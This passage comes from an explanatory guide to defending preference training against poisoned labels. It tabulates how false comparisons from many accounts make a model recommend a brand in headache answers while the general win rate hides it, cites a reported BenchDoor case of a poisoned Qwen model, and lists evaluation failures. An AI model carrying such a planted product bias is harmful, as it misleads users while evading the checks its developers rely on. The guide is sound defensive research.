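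Before the test, the company sets two conditions. The win rate on 2,000 general prompts may fall by at most 1 point from the clean baseline, and the model may recommend the brand in at most 5% of answers to 500 questions about headaches.

| Data | Training | General win rate | Recommends the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | DPO | 62.0% | 2% |
| Clean | Robust loss | 61.6% | 2% |
| 500 random flips | Robust loss | 61.5% | 2% |
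| 500 false comparisons, 10 accounts | DPO | 61.9% | 47% |
| 500 false comparisons, 10 accounts | Robust loss | 61.5% | 38% |
| 500 false comparisons, 10 accounts | Robust loss, equal weight per account on each topic | 61.3% | 4% |
| 500 false comparisons, 150 accounts | Robust loss, equal weight per account on each topic | 61.3% | 33% |

The robust loss fails the second condition badly, because the model recommends the brand in 38% of answers about headaches, even though it passes every test based on its general win rate. This failure would be very hard to detect from the general win rate. If headaches account for 0.5% of ordinary prompts, the extra recommendations would lower the win rate by less than 0.2 points even if every one of them lost its comparison, while the sampling error with 2,000 prompts is 1.1 points.

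Giving each account equal weight on each topic brings the rate down to 4% when the attacker has ten accounts. With 150, he has as many accounts as there are honest people labelling the topic, and the attack works again. The company should reject the robust loss alone as a defence. It should accept the robust loss combined with equal weighting only if it can keep one attacker close to ten accounts, and it should test numbers between ten and 150 to find where the protection ends.

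*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports an observed case of this pattern. The Qwen model trained on poisoned comparisons improved by 18.3 points on a helpfulness benchmark, but the attack also succeeded more often on new prompts. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have concluded that the data was good.

### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
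| The test covers only random noise | The results give an error rate but do not say which comparisons were false |
| The attack was too weak | The undefended model is hardly damaged either |
| The defence learns little from anyone | The model scores the same with and without an attack, and stays close to the reference model |
| The settings depend on hindsight | The best result needs the true corrupted share or a clean validation set |
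| The limit applies to the wrong unit | Protection disappears when the same false comparisons come from more accounts |
| The estimate counts honest disagreement | The estimated share stays high on data that people have carefully checked |
| Trimming removes one group's feedback | One language, region or topic loses far more of its comparisons than the others |

The last failure is easy to miss, because the model may score better on average once the filter has deleted a dissenting group's comparisons. A developer can look for it by comparing deletion rates across groups. If a filter deletes 10% of all comparisons but 40% of those from one region, people from that region should relabel a sample of the deleted ones. If they mostly confirm the original labels, the filter is removing their preferences rather than errors. This check requires records of where each comparison came from, so it will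 miss any group the developer did not record.
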